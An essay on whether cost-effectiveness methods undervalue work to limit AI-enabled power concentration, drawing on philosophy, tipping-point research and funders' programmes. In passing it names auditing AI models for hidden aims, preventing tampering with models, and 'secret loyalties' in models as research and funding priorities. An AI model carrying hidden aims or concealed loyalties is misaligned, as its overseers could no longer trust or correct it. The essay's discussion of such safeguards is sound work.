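# Can Concentrations of Power Be Reduced? Cost-Effectiveness, Social Tipping Points and the Limits on Those Who Control AI

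## What is being limited, and how problems are compared

Power is concentrated when a few people or organisations make the important decisions and others cannot check or remove them. Constitutions, elections, competition law and a free press all exist partly to prevent this. In the past few years, a small number of researchers and funders have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could concentrate power far more than ever before, and have begun to spend money on preventing that.

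It is hard to tell whether such spending achieves anything. A charity that hands out bednets can count them, but a group that presses for a law for ten years may get nothing, or may get a law that would have passed anyway. Three questions recur in the debate. Do the usual methods for comparing good causes undervalue work to reduce concentrations of power? Can a small, determined effort tip a whole society into a new state, making the size of the effort a poor guide to its effect? And how should anyone judge work that takes decades and meets opposition?

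### Power to do things, power over people

Philosophers distinguish *power-to*, the ability to bring something about (a country can build dams), from *power-over*, the hold that one person has on another (a general commands his troops). Max Weber's classic definition of power-over, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, is the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his will despite resistance. Robert Dahl defined it more plainly in 1957, saying that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

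Philosophers disagree about how separate power-to and power-over are. Pansardi, in *Power to and power over* (2012), argues that power-to also involves social relations, so both terms describe aspects of one kind of social fact. Morriss, in *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, accepts that people depend on one another but treats this as a fact about the world that doesn't change the concept of power as an ability. His reading is more useful here because if people's need for each other to do large things is only a fact about the world, a technology could change it.

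*Extreme power concentration* relies on this distinction. The analysis, published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, argues that automation could put most of the power to earn money and get things done into a few hands, and that those few could then turn it into political power over everybody else. Existing laws and institutions might block this second step, and most proposals for limiting power aim to make sure that they do.

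Power is already very unequal. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the three richest men have about $1 trillion between them, while more than 800 million people live on under $3 a day and nearly six billion have no free and fair elections where they live. Yet no company's revenue reaches 1 per cent of world GDP. Walmart has the largest, at $680 billion, which is about 0.6 per cent of the world's $110 trillion. Even that overstates Walmart's share, because its revenue includes the cost of the goods it buys in, and GDP does not double-count such costs.

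In the extreme case, a small number of people make *all* the important decisions about the future. A dictator who rules one country or a company that captures one government falls short of this, because no single institution today makes all those decisions. 80,000 Hours treats such a seizure as a possible step towards the extreme case. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, break the extreme case into three parts: AI lets an actor acquire power, the actor uses it to disempower most people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Remedies can be sorted by the part they act on. A rule that gives many organisations access to the best AI models acts on acquisition, a court that can strike down an order acts on disempowerment, and a term limit acts on entrenchment.

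Funders draw the boundary in much the same place. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a call for grant applications that closed in July 2026, describes the danger as a small group gaining "durable control over the lives of everyone else", and steers applicants away from existing inequalities. But nearly all the evidence about limiting power comes from ordinary cases, because the extreme one has never happened. That evidence applies to the extreme case only to the extent that the same methods would still work there.

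AI could concentrate power by replacing the labour of people whose cooperation rulers and owners have needed. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Soldiers, officials and employees can object, resign or talk to a journalist, so any large undertaking depends on enough of them being willing to take part. If AI systems do most of that work, whoever controls the systems has far fewer people to persuade. How far this will go is uncertain, and 80,000 Hours also lists reasons why power might stay distributed: AI progress could level off, competition could keep capable models in many hands, or voters and the press could react in time.

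### Good done per dollar

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares options by the expected good each achieves per unit of money or labour. Health economists routinely express the benefits of a vaccine and an operation in the same unit, the quality-adjusted life year (roughly, one year of life in full health), and divide by the cost. Expected good weights each outcome by its probability, so a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as a certain 10 per cent reduction. The analysis counts only *counterfactual impact*, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the effort. A campaign for a law that would have passed anyway has no impact beyond any benefit from the law passing sooner.

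80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls this direct approach sensible when studies of past projects exist and the options share an outcome. It also says the approach is extremely hard in many cases. Its first example is political advocacy, where circumstances keep changing, so what worked on one legislature may fail on the next.

For such cases people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, often use a rougher estimate made at the level of a whole problem. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project to find good causes for donors, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a mathematical form in late 2014. In that version, as the EA Forum's *ITN framework* sets it out, one multiplies three factors:

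- Importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

The share of the problem solved is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability, so it cancels when the factors are multiplied. The percentage increase in resources cancels in the same way between tractability and neglectedness. This leaves good done ÷ extra dollar (or extra person), which is the quantity of interest. Splitting it into three factors is useful because three modest guesses may be easier to make, and to argue about, than one large one.

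As an example with invented numbers, suppose that ending bribery in a country's public contracts would be worth 50,000 healthy years of life, that campaigners now spend $2 million fighting it, and that doubling this sum would solve 5 per cent of the problem.

| Factor | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 50,000 healthy years ÷ 100% of the problem | 500 healthy years per 1% solved |
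| Tractability | 5% solved ÷ 100% more resources | 0.05% solved per 1% more resources |
| Neglectedness | 100% more resources ÷ $2,000,000 | 0.00005% more resources per dollar |

Multiplying the results gives 500 × 0.05 × 0.00005 = 0.00125 healthy years per dollar, or one healthy year for $800. A rougher calculation gives the same answer, since another $2 million buys 5 per cent of 50,000 healthy years, which is 2,500 years at $800 each. Both calculations treat every dollar of the second $2 million as equally useful, which is seldom true in practice.

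Tractability is typically the hardest of the three factors to score, according to 80,000 Hours, because it means anticipating the future. One can look up a budget but has to guess what doubling it would do. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that a doubling might remove 10 to 100 per cent of the damage where progress is easy and only 1 per cent where it is slow. With those figures, a healthy year in the bribery example costs between $40 and $4,000. That range is so wide that the guess about tractability can settle the ranking by itself.

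How an analyst defines the boundaries of a problem can be just as misleading. Courts, legislatures, universities and newspapers already work on limiting power, mostly without AI in mind. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning the people and money consciously devoted to the problem. It accounts for everything else by lowering the tractability score, because doubling a tiny specialist field adds little to the total work already under way. An analyst who counts only the specialists without lowering tractability will make work on the problem look much more cost-effective than it is.

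### When a small push has a large effect

The three-factor formula works best when each additional dollar does a little less than the one before. That pattern doesn't hold at a social tipping point, past which a social change reinforces itself, so that a small further push has a large effect that is hard to reverse.

*Social tipping processes for sustainability* (Winkelmann, Donges and colleagues, 2020) starts from an earlier definition by Manjana Milkoreit and colleagues, which has three features. The change is nonlinear, meaning that a small final cause has a disproportionately large effect. Feedback inside the system drives the change, as each person who changes makes others more likely to do so. The change also has limited reversibility, though the definition describes the new state only as "often irreversible".

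A social change can be sudden without being a tipping point. Suppose a ban ends smoking in every bar on the day it takes effect, but smokers would light up again on the day it was repealed. The change would be a tipping point if, after enough people had stopped, the remaining smokers felt conspicuous and stopped too, and smoking did not return without the ban.

Real cases tend to show some of the marks of a social tipping point and leave others uncertain. Winkelmann and colleagues describe the school strikes for the climate, which one Swedish pupil began, as a *potential* example. In German polls, the share of people who named the environment as an important problem rose from roughly 5 per cent in autumn 2018 to between 40 and 60 per cent a year later. The rise was clearly nonlinear, and the protests spread from person to person, which is consistent with feedback. But priorities shifted during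 the pandemic, and when the paper was written it was unclear whether the climate would stay on the agenda, so the steep rise in concern does not establish that the change will last.

The same paper gives two cautions about deliberately tipping a society. First, nobody can yet predict when a social system will tip, or reliably say where it will settle afterwards. Second, unlike a melting ice sheet, a society is made up of people who notice what is happening to them, so opponents can set up counter-pressures that slow or redirect a change even after the tipping point.

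Two terms from this literature are easy to confuse. A *committed minority* is a set of people who hold to a new norm or demand regardless of what others do. The *critical mass* is the share of a group that must adopt a change before the rest follow. Suppose (invented numbers again) that a town will switch to a new custom once 25 per cent of residents have adopted it. A committed 5 per cent could be enough if they can draw in another 20 per cent who will join when they see others joining. Without those followers, the same 5 per cent could hold out for years and change nothing. The size of the committed minority equals the critical mass only when nobody else moves early. Winkelmann and colleagues describe the same research, by Damon Centola, once as showing a critical mass of 20 to 30 per cent and once in terms of the size of a committed minority, so it helps to check what a percentage in this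 field refers to.

### Three meanings of "neglected"

People can mean different things when they call work on power "neglected", and evidence that it is neglected in one sense does little to show that it is neglected in another.

They may mean that the problem is *thinly funded*, with few people and little money going into it, which can be checked by counting. They may mean that it is *low-scored*, with some method of comparison ranking it below other problems, which can be checked by looking at the ranking. Or they may mean that it is *underrated*, with a score lower than the good that work on it would do. This last claim is the one that matters for the methods, and it can't be established from budgets or rankings.

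A problem can fit one of these meanings without fitting another. AI-enabled concentration of power is thinly funded, with only a few dozen people working on it by 80,000 Hours' count, but the same organisation places it among the most pressing problems in the world, so it is not low-scored there. Mass political organising is closer to the reverse. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* quotes at length the socialist writer Nathan J. Robinson, who complains that effective altruism's two leading manifestos leave out campaigns such as Fight for 15, the American movement for a higher minimum wage. Those campaigns have plenty of participants, but he argues that effective altruists underrate them.

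The complaint reflects a disagreement about whether a movement's size is a reason to join it. Effective altruists think a large movement has probably already done the most useful things, so one more member adds little. The left thinks shifting power takes a great many people, so a large movement is the one worth joining. If the left is right about how power shifts, low funding could be a bad sign for a cause.

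Even within the framework, a lack of funding does not by itself show that a problem deserves more. 80,000 Hours says that neglectedness is a good sign only if others neglect the problem for bad reasons, and gives ageing as an example of a problem neglected partly because many scientists think it is very hard to solve. A low score may also be correct. To show that cost-effectiveness methods underrate work on power, a critic has to either find a fault in the method that lowers the score or estimate the benefits another way and get a higher result.

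## The case that cost-effectiveness methods undervalue work on power

Philosophers who think that cost-effectiveness methods underrate work on power have mostly looked for a fault in the method. Their argument grew out of an older one about charity. Wollstonecraft, Marx, Mill and Martin Luther King held that almsgiving treats the symptoms of poverty but not its causes, which lie in laws and institutions. Lechterman (2020), in *The Effective Altruist’s Political Problem*, calls this the palliative critique. When it is applied to effective altruism, people usually call it the *institutional critique*. Critics argue that donors who rely on cost-effectiveness estimates buy bednets and deworming pills but neglect the failures of government that let malaria and worms persist.

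The philosopher Amia Srinivasan gave the best-known statement of this case in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of a book by William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism. She wrote that the movement "doesn’t try to understand how power works, except to better align itself with it". She also conceded that nothing in its principles requires this, and that people committed to whatever does the most good might end up supporting an anti-capitalist revolution.

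She doubted whether anyone could do the calculation. MacAskill had done one for an Oxford student who was thinking of going into politics. He put the student's odds of becoming an MP at one in thirty, estimated the resources an MP controls, and valued her running for Parliament at £8 million. To do the same for a would-be revolutionary, he would have had to estimate the value and probability of a society unlike any that exists.

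Lechterman argues that expected-value calculations favour political work even when their inputs are unreliable. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Thomas Pogge that a handful of alterable international rules cost the world's poor nearly $1 trillion a year. By comparison, private giving from rich countries to developing ones came to $64 billion in 2014. If a campaign had a 1 per cent chance of winning back a tenth of Pogge's trillion for a single year, its expected value would be $1 billion, so it would be a bargain at $100 million. But the 1 per cent is invented, and nobody knows how to replace it with a better number.

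In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) extended the critique to technology. They wrote that many people in and around the field of existential risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, dismiss control of technology because of "a perceived lack of tractability" and pay less attention to the political and economic forces that produce dangerous technologies. They thought the field had never properly defended this judgement, and cited as a counterexample a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification that seems to have curtailed research on the technology.

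In early 2023 about ten effective altruists similarly complained in an anonymous essay that the three-factor framework leaves out tipping points, how solving one problem helps with other problems, and the harm a response can do.

Together, the critics describe at least five ways a score could come out too low, some much better supported than others.

### What a trial can measure

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people or villages to receive a programme or go without it, then compare the two groups. They can test bednets this way, but, as Lechterman points out, they can't randomly assign citizens to countries with different health systems. A donor who insists on this kind of evidence will therefore end up with projects that are small, local and quick.

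If that is right, we would expect an evaluator who demands trials to recommend almost nothing except goods handed directly to individuals. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, fits this prediction. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, report that each of its nine top charities at the time was supported by several trials. The only exception they name is VillageReach, an earlier charity that GiveWell listed briefly based on non-randomised studies.

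So the filter is real, at least for charities that fight poverty, but it is harder to show that the work it excludes is better than the work it lets through. Côté and Steuwer imagine a test that detects nearly every effective health programme but misses nearly every effective political campaign. A campaign that failed this test could be excellent or useless. But they also cite American research in which up to 75 per cent of the social programmes tested had no measurable benefit, and some did harm. This leaves little reason to assume that an untested campaign works.

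Trials may also overstate the benefits of the projects that pass. Mouser (2023), in *Mutual Aid as Effective Altruism*, quotes the political scientist Emily Clough on how free bednets might reduce the pressure on a government to build its own programme, which might have protected more people. A trial would detect a fall in malaria but would probably miss this effect. It is unclear how often this happens, and Lechterman notes that GiveWell admitted it had little information about it.

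These criticisms apply to evaluators' habit of preferring evidence from trials. Someone who wants to do the most good per dollar has no reason to ignore a large benefit because the evidence for it is rough. The habit also explains less about AI than about poverty, since nobody evaluates work on AI catastrophes by running trials. Srinivasan's complaint about that work is nearly the opposite. She objects that its supporters multiply a minute probability by 10<sup>52</sup> possible future lives and conclude that the work does more good than helping anyone alive. If people who accept such calculations would pass over work on power, a preference for trials can't be the reason.

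### Dividing the credit

It usually takes several groups to pass a law. Suppose a law against bribery is worth 900 healthy years of life (an invented figure) and needs lawyers to draft it, campaigners to win votes for it and journalists to expose the scandal that gets it onto the agenda. If any one of these groups is missing, the law fails, so each group's counterfactual impact is the full 900 years. The three impacts add up to 2,700 healthy years, three times what the law produced.

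The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing out the gains from cooperation, avoids the double counting. If contributors join one at a time, each one's share is the amount the total rises when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. Here the total jumps from 0 to 900 when the last of the three groups joins. Each group is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of 900, or 300.

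The result changes if some of the groups can substitute for each other. Suppose the law needs the lawyers and only one of two campaigns, A or B, but both campaigns work on it. Campaign A's counterfactual impact is zero, since B would have been enough, and B's is zero for the same reason. Yet if neither had worked on it, there would be no law. In the Shapley calculation, A makes the difference only when the lawyers come first, A second and B third. This is one of six possible orders, so A's share is 150 healthy years.

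| Who is needed | Contributor | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | Lawyers | 900 | 300 |
| | Campaigners | 900 | 300 |
| | Journalists | 900 | 300 |
| Lawyers and either campaign | Lawyers | 900 | 600 |
| | Campaign A | 0 | 150 |
| | Campaign B | 0 | 150 |

Shared credit can make counterfactual scores too low or too high, though critics tend to assume it only lowers them. Scores are too low when two campaigns back each other up, because each looks dispensable while the other exists, and a large movement contains many groups like that. Scores are too high when every group is necessary, because each gets credit for the whole result. A funder who adds up the scores of three such groups will think they achieved three times what they did.

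The Shapley value isn't always the better guide either. In the earlier case where all three groups are needed, the right choice can depend on who has already committed, even if each group could produce 400 healthy years elsewhere. If two have committed, the third should join, because joining adds 900. If it compared its Shapley value of 300 with the 400 it could produce elsewhere, it would leave, and 500 healthy years would be lost. But if all three are still free to choose, groups using Shapley values would rightly work separately and produce 1,200 in total. If each instead joined because it expected the other two to, they would produce only 900.

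Côté and Steuwer accept the Shapley value in principle but doubt that anyone can use it where it matters. To calculate it, an evaluator has to know what every possible set of contributors would have achieved. With three contributors there are eight such sets, counting the empty one, and with twenty there are more than a million. For a project like ending an oppressive custom, nobody knows beforehand which sets would be enough. Doing the most good can still be the aim, but the evaluator may have no reliable way to pursue it. The arithmetic is certain, but the claim that this problem has led funders to underrate work on power is conjecture.

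### One donor's dollar

Evaluators often predict the effect of the next dollar from the effect of earlier ones. They divide a programme's past benefits by its costs, or, if they have better records, the latest rise in benefits by the latest rise in costs. Côté and Steuwer call this *myopic marginalism*. It works for bednets, because the next thousand nets will do about as much good as the last thousand. But it fails for a campaign that has to reach a tipping point, because the campaign shows little benefit until it succeeds, and by then it may not need more money.

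Mouser describes a related error, which he calls the *firefighter's treadmill*. Someone who assumes everyone else's behaviour will stay the same, and asks what one extra person can do about a political system, will usually conclude "nothing" and go back to rescuing people one at a time.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10,000 people acting together would raise the chance of a reform by 30 percentage points, and that the reform is worth a million healthy years. Their effort has an expected value of 300,000 healthy years, or 30 per person. Each person's average contribution to the chance of reform is only 0.003 of a percentage point, but multiplying that by a million healthy years still gives 30. The calculation goes wrong if someone rounds the contribution down to zero or assumes that the other 9,999 people won't act.

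Mouser treats the choice between individual and collective analysis as largely a technical matter, and notes that MacAskill said in a 2017 talk that effective altruists could do more together than separately. Srinivasan thinks the problem is more fundamental, and objects to treating the individual, rather than "the community, class or state", as the proper object of moral theorising. But a community or class could still ask how to do the most good with what it has, so even her objection is compatible with the principle of doing the most good.

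If the mechanism matters in practice, small donors should underrate political work more than large ones do, because a foundation that can pay for a whole campaign can judge it as a whole. Work on AI risk depends heavily on a few large funders, so the mechanism probably does little to explain any neglect of work on power in that field.

### Results that come late

Lechterman says that persuading powerful people to give up their advantages takes many years. This delay can lower the work's cost-effectiveness score, partly because economists often discount future benefits. At 4 per cent a year, a benefit that arrives in 30 years counts for 31 per cent of its full value. Effective altruists, however, generally refuse to discount people's welfare merely because they will live later. Lechterman argues that, by their own standards, they should put reform before direct aid, because he assumes that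 good institutions tend to sustain themselves and so help every later generation too.

Other reasons to mark down slow work are sound. If a project has a 5 per cent chance each year of failing permanently, its chance of surviving for 20 years is only 36 per cent. A limit on AI developers that takes 20 years to win may also come too late to matter.

Evaluators would be biased if they penalised delay more than its effect on expected benefit and risk justifies, say because they want results before the next round of grants. One could test this by comparing the scores of fast and slow projects that have the same expected benefit and risks. Without such a comparison, this is the most speculative of the five mechanisms, and it too concerns how the methods are used in practice.

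### Who does the sums

Srinivasan suspected that effective altruism succeeded partly because it comforts people who enjoy the status quo. She worried that its calculations are loose enough to produce the answers donors want. She also observed that technology billionaires were funding research that made work on computers look like the most important humanitarian cause.

Cremer and Kemp documented the field's funding. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy, founded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021. Cremer and Kemp both worked at research centres with ties to such donors. In the published version of their paper, *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024), they describe the field's dominant approach as aligned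 with "the interests of elites who are also contributing to existential risk".

An evaluator can have wealthy donors and reach a conclusion that suits them without being biased. It would be stronger evidence of bias if evaluators called limits on the donors' own industry intractable but accepted equally difficult limits on other industries. Cremer and Kemp noticed something like this in 2021. Scholars of existential risk were often willing to stop dangerous research in biology but seldom in AI, and Cremer and Kemp had seen no convincing argument that bans were more feasible in biology. They suggested that scholars might be less willing to stop AI research because they want AI, which is central to the future that many in the field hope for.

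This is suggestive, but it has other possible explanations, such as the far larger commercial stakes in AI. The observation also predates the campaigns for a pause in AI development, and it fits poorly with the high ranking that 80,000 Hours now gives to AI-enabled concentration of power.

There is better evidence that people who depend on a funder keep their criticism to themselves. While Cremer and Kemp were writing their paper, senior scholars told them privately that they could lose funding for criticising the movement's central figures, though the pair did not know whether the fear was justified. MacAskill responded by offering to help fund critical work. The ten or so effective altruists who wrote the 2023 essay withheld their names for fear of losing grants and jobs. They cited an entry in the movement's 2022 contest for criticism of itself. Its author, also using a pseudonym, had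 warned against taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. The entry won nothing, and Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed that November.

Testimony like this shows that the fear exists, and fear is enough to keep some criticism from being written. It can't show that funders punish critics, or that work on power would score higher if critics had nothing to fear. It also isn't an argument against maximising good per dollar, because a method can be sound even when the people applying it are biased.

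### Power that nobody can check

In *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*, the political theorist Gwilym David Blunt attacks the principle. He belongs to the republican tradition in philosophy, which holds that people are unfree whenever somebody has uncontrolled power over them, even if that person never uses it.

Blunt asks readers to imagine that a billionaire comes to their door and offers them a far better life than they could otherwise hope for if they become his slave. The billionaire promises to use his power only for their good. Blunt would refuse, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to philanthropy. The Gates Foundation spends about $5 billion a year, comparable to the foreign aid of a country like Australia. Blunt grants that it has been more farsighted than governments, partly because it escapes the constraints on them, but he holds that power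 over people's lives needs constraints "even at the cost of its effectiveness". He warns of a despotism trap, in which a movement that cares only about effectiveness sees each constraint as an obstacle and removes it.

One answer is to put freedom from domination on the list of goods to be maximised. Côté and Steuwer leave room for this, since their definition of effective altruism doesn't say what counts as good. But a maximiser trades one good against another, and would accept an unaccountable foundation if it freed enough people elsewhere, which Blunt would not. This disagreement is moral, so further evidence about what works can't settle it.

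Lechterman's argument also poses a problem for donors who accept the institutional critique. He warns that if affluent people move their money from aid into advocacy, they may drown out citizens who have less to spend. A billionaire who funds a campaign against concentrated power is exercising such power himself, and the public can't vote him out.

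## The case that cost-effectiveness methods can handle political work

Defenders of effective altruism reply that most of these criticisms are objections to bad estimates, not to the aim of doing the most good. If reforming a law would do more good per dollar than handing out bednets, a person with that aim should pay for the reform.

Brian Berkey, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a careful version of this reply in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2017), arguing that no form of the critique is both plausible and at odds with the movement's core commitments. A critic who says only that reform would do more good than aid may be right, but an effective altruist could agree. Other critics reject the core commitments, and Berkey argues that their objections fail.

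Some critics appeal to collective duties, arguing that people together ought to end an unjust arrangement, so each person ought to do their part. Berkey denies that doing one's part generally takes priority over helping people in other ways, regardless of what others are likely to do. If launching a lifeboat takes ten people and nine have gone home, the tenth should throw a rope to the swimmer he can reach. Critics could also give reform so much weight that it comes first even with almost no chance of success. Berkey says this requires denying that the reasons for joining an effort weaken as its prospects get worse. He adds that respect for today's poor can't require people to put reform first, because reform is slow and would mostly help other people later.

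None of this counts against political work as such. Berkey allows that effective altruists should perhaps *all* be spending most of their time and money on institutional reform. He expects modest reforms to be more cost-effective than revolution where they are easier to achieve and carry less risk of unforeseen harm. He adds that effective altruists already support attempts to prevent human extinction, which have a low chance of doing any good but would do an enormous amount if they worked. The same is true of some political reforms, so the movement should be open to them too. Berkey suspects that many of the critics think spending on extinction prevention is misguided, and he doubts that they have a principled reason for backing one kind of long shot and rejecting the other.

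The reply works, but a principle that permits both bednets and revolution doesn't determine which to fund, so the choice depends on the estimates. Broi (2019), in *Effective altruism and systemic change*, suggests that critics should therefore challenge two working assumptions instead of the principle. The first is diminishing returns, meaning that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The second is that people take the easiest opportunities first, so a field with few workers still has its easiest gains to offer. Neither assumption holds for a campaign that has to reach a tipping point.

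### Paying for long shots

A funder who practises *hits-based giving* expects most grants to fail and a few large successes to make up for them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a foundation makes 20 grants of $500,000 to groups seeking changes in the law. Nineteen achieve nothing, and the twentieth wins a law that adds 50,000 healthy years of life. The foundation has spent $10 million in total, or $200 per healthy year, which is a very good result. A funder who required each grant to be likely to succeed would have rejected all 20.

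Longview Philanthropy takes this approach in its programme on power concentration. In its 2026 call for proposals, it says it regularly supports projects that "may not pan out", but it also lists cost-effectiveness among its criteria and wants high budgets to come with high expected impact. Applicants have to give a credible account of how their work would reduce the risk, show a record of comparable work or some promise of it, and say what could go wrong, but Longview doesn't ask them for a trial.

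Hits-based giving can make it hard to tell good judgement from bad for years. If a funder backs 13 projects that each have a 1 in 20 chance of success, there is a 51 per cent chance that all 13 fail. If each has only a 1 in 100 chance, that figure rises to 88 per cent. So 13 failures in a row should make an observer only somewhat more suspicious of the funder. Longview Philanthropy tries to learn sooner by checking in with grantees and asking whether each grant has made the world better, how it has done against expectations, and whether Longview would make it again. These questions are most useful when the funder wrote down its expectations beforehand.

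The arithmetic also assumes that a failed grant loses only the money. David Manheim (2025), in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, doubts this for attempts to steer the long-term future. He thinks it plausible that most such attempts would help in some futures and do harm in others, and that nobody can say which futures are more likely. If a grant has a 5 per cent chance of a large benefit and a 4 per cent chance of an equally large harm, its expected value is a fifth of what it would be without the harm. Manheim makes an exception for preventing extinction, where he thinks the dangers are better known, but his doubt would still apply to keeping power from becoming entrenched for generations.

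### A high rank without a known solution

80,000 Hours uses cost-effectiveness methods and gives AI-enabled power concentration its top label, "highest priority". It does so while admitting that nobody yet knows how much can be done about the problem, because so few people have tried anything. If cost-effectiveness methods shut out work on power, the organisations that use them would be expected to rank it low.

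An expected-value calculation can handle political work with uncertain results because it needs only an average over the possible outcomes. Suppose that doubling the effort on a problem has a 1 in 5 chance of removing 10 per cent of it and otherwise removes nothing. The average is 2 per cent. If the problem is 20 times as large as a more familiar one, doubling the effort does, on average, twice as much good as removing 20 per cent of the familiar one for certain.

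But 80,000 Hours hasn't published a calculation like that. Its profile has no numbers for the problem's scale or tractability, and 80,000 Hours labels the profile's depth "exploratory". The ranking therefore shows that people who think in terms of cost-effectiveness can take work on power seriously, but it is much weaker evidence that they can calculate what the work is worth.

The examples 80,000 Hours gives of things that "seem quite tractable" are technical: auditing AI models for hidden aims, and tightening security inside AI companies to prevent tampering with models. It also wants people to develop and press for policies that spread power over AI more widely, but calls this agenda less well defined than the technical ones. A critic could fairly say that 80,000 Hours ranked the problem highly while the political work was still vague.

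80,000 Hours advises most readers to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly, partly because clumsy efforts could backfire and there are few jobs. But it tells people who are well placed to help that the work is "pretty likely to be your best option".

### Who is paying, and how much

The publicly announced funding is recent. The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* offered up to $4 million, with reviews of applications in July and October 2024. The institute made 13 awards. Two news organisations, CalMatters and The Markup, will track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. The Institute for Security and Technology will work out when American competition authorities should consider national security in cases about AI. Formation Research will try to forecast how power structures could become permanent. The announcement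 gives no sums, but the institute had expected to pay $100,000 to $500,000 per project, so the 13 awards would total between $1.3 million and $4 million if it kept to its limit.

In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round on the subject, a $4 million programme, though it said more money was available privately. Its count of a few dozen people working on the subject includes part-timers. A researcher who mapped the field in 2026 guessed that perhaps a dozen worked on it full-time. Both figures are rough, but they are compatible.

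Longview's call is larger. It lists twelve priority areas, including secret loyalties in AI models, oversight of government AI, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and building computing capacity in democracies. Typical grants would start at between $100,000 and $2 million a year and last 6 to 18 months. One such grant in each area would cost between $1.2 million and $24 million a year. Longview also offered money to individuals who wanted to move into the field. Applications closed on 2 July 2026, and no awards appear to have become public by early October.

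Both funders exclude much of what critics mean by politics. Longview won't fund partisan projects or attempts to influence elections. The Future of Life Institute discouraged applicants who would simply "double-down" on existing ways of preventing concentration without adapting them to AI. Longview also prefers work that produces something useful in months, which looks like the impatience critics complain of. It favours quick results because it thinks hard-to-reverse steps towards extreme concentration could come within five years, but it remains open to longer projects.

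The field looks much better funded if it is defined more broadly. Ten foundations have pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a fund meant to make AI serve the public and not only the companies building it, according to *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund*, a post on Granted AI's company blog. The fund announced its first grants, totaling more than $18 million, in May 2026. The pledge is 125 times the Future of Life Institute's ceiling. Some of that money may well go toward limiting the power of AI companies, but little of it has to address the extreme case.

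### Putting a price on protest

James Özden founded Social Change Lab, a research group, to study whether protest is a cost-effective way to bring about change, much as GiveWell evaluates bednets. *Initial research on social movements & protest* (Özden and Glover, 2022) describes a programme that begins with climate change and animal advocacy and might extend, more speculatively, to existential risks.

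His early analysis covered Extinction Rebellion, a British-founded climate movement known for blocking roads and bridges. Depending on the measure, he found it between 0.4 and 32 times as cost-effective as the climate charities that effective altruists recommended. At the low end of that range, donors would have done better to keep giving to the charities. He made the optimistic case to philanthropists in the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Protest Movements Could Be More Effective Than the Best Charities*, whose subtitle calls protest movements "woefully underfunded".

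The invented figures below show how an estimate of this kind can span a factor of 80. A movement spends about £1 million, and the government then adopts a climate policy. To calculate the protests' cost-effectiveness, an analyst has to estimate how much the policy will cut emissions and what share of that cut would not have happened without the protests.

| Input | Cautious value | Generous value | How far it moves the result |
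|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | £1.2 million | £0.8 million | 1.5 times |
| Emissions the policy cuts | 50 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes | 3 times |
| Share due to the protests | 0.1% | 5% | 50 times |

Cutting a tonne costs £24 with the cautious values and about 11p with the generous ones. Almost all of the difference comes from the counterfactual in the last row, which doesn't appear in any set of accounts. Social Change Lab has studied it using literature reviews, opinion polls and interviews with experts and policymakers. A poll can detect a change in public opinion after a protest, but estimating how that change affects policy is still largely a matter of judgement.

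People who know the history well disagree about that step. In a discussion below Manheim's essay, Nick Laing listed reforms that he thought had mostly needed organising and protest, including the abolition of slavery, votes for women and free HIV treatment. Manheim replied that other reforms on the list had happened without protest, and that protest therefore helps but isn't always necessary, though he granted that the counterfactual is effectively impossible to know. Mo Putera, who admires Özden's work, advised taking charts of such superlative results "with a metric ton of salt".

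Volunteering also makes costs hard to measure. If 5,000 people each gave 40 hours to the invented movement, their time, valued at £12 an hour, would come to £2.4 million, more than twice what the movement spent. A donor deciding where to give might leave this out, but anyone asking whether society should put more effort into protest has to include it.

A more serious difficulty is that Extinction Rebellion was already famous when Özden studied it. A donor choosing in advance would have faced many small groups with similar hopes. Suppose only one in 20 succeeds, the rest achieve nothing, and all cost the same. A donor who can't tell them apart gets, on average, a twentieth of the successful group's result, so a range of 0.4 to 32 becomes 0.02 to 1.6. Researchers at Social Change Lab accept that most protest movements achieve little, and they consider predicting the exceptions one of their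 hardest questions.

Even so, the exercise is useful because it identifies the two things a funder most needs to learn, which are how much credit a successful movement deserves and whether anyone can spot one early. The calculation also revealed a research opportunity that would be a small investment by the standards of hits-based giving. Özden estimated a 30 per cent chance that two person-years of research on social movements would find something more cost-effective than the existing options in some areas.

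### Whether others tried and gave up

A field may have few workers because people tried, got nowhere and left. Low staffing would then be a bad sign, but someone who assumes that neglected fields still have low-hanging fruit would mistake it for a good one.

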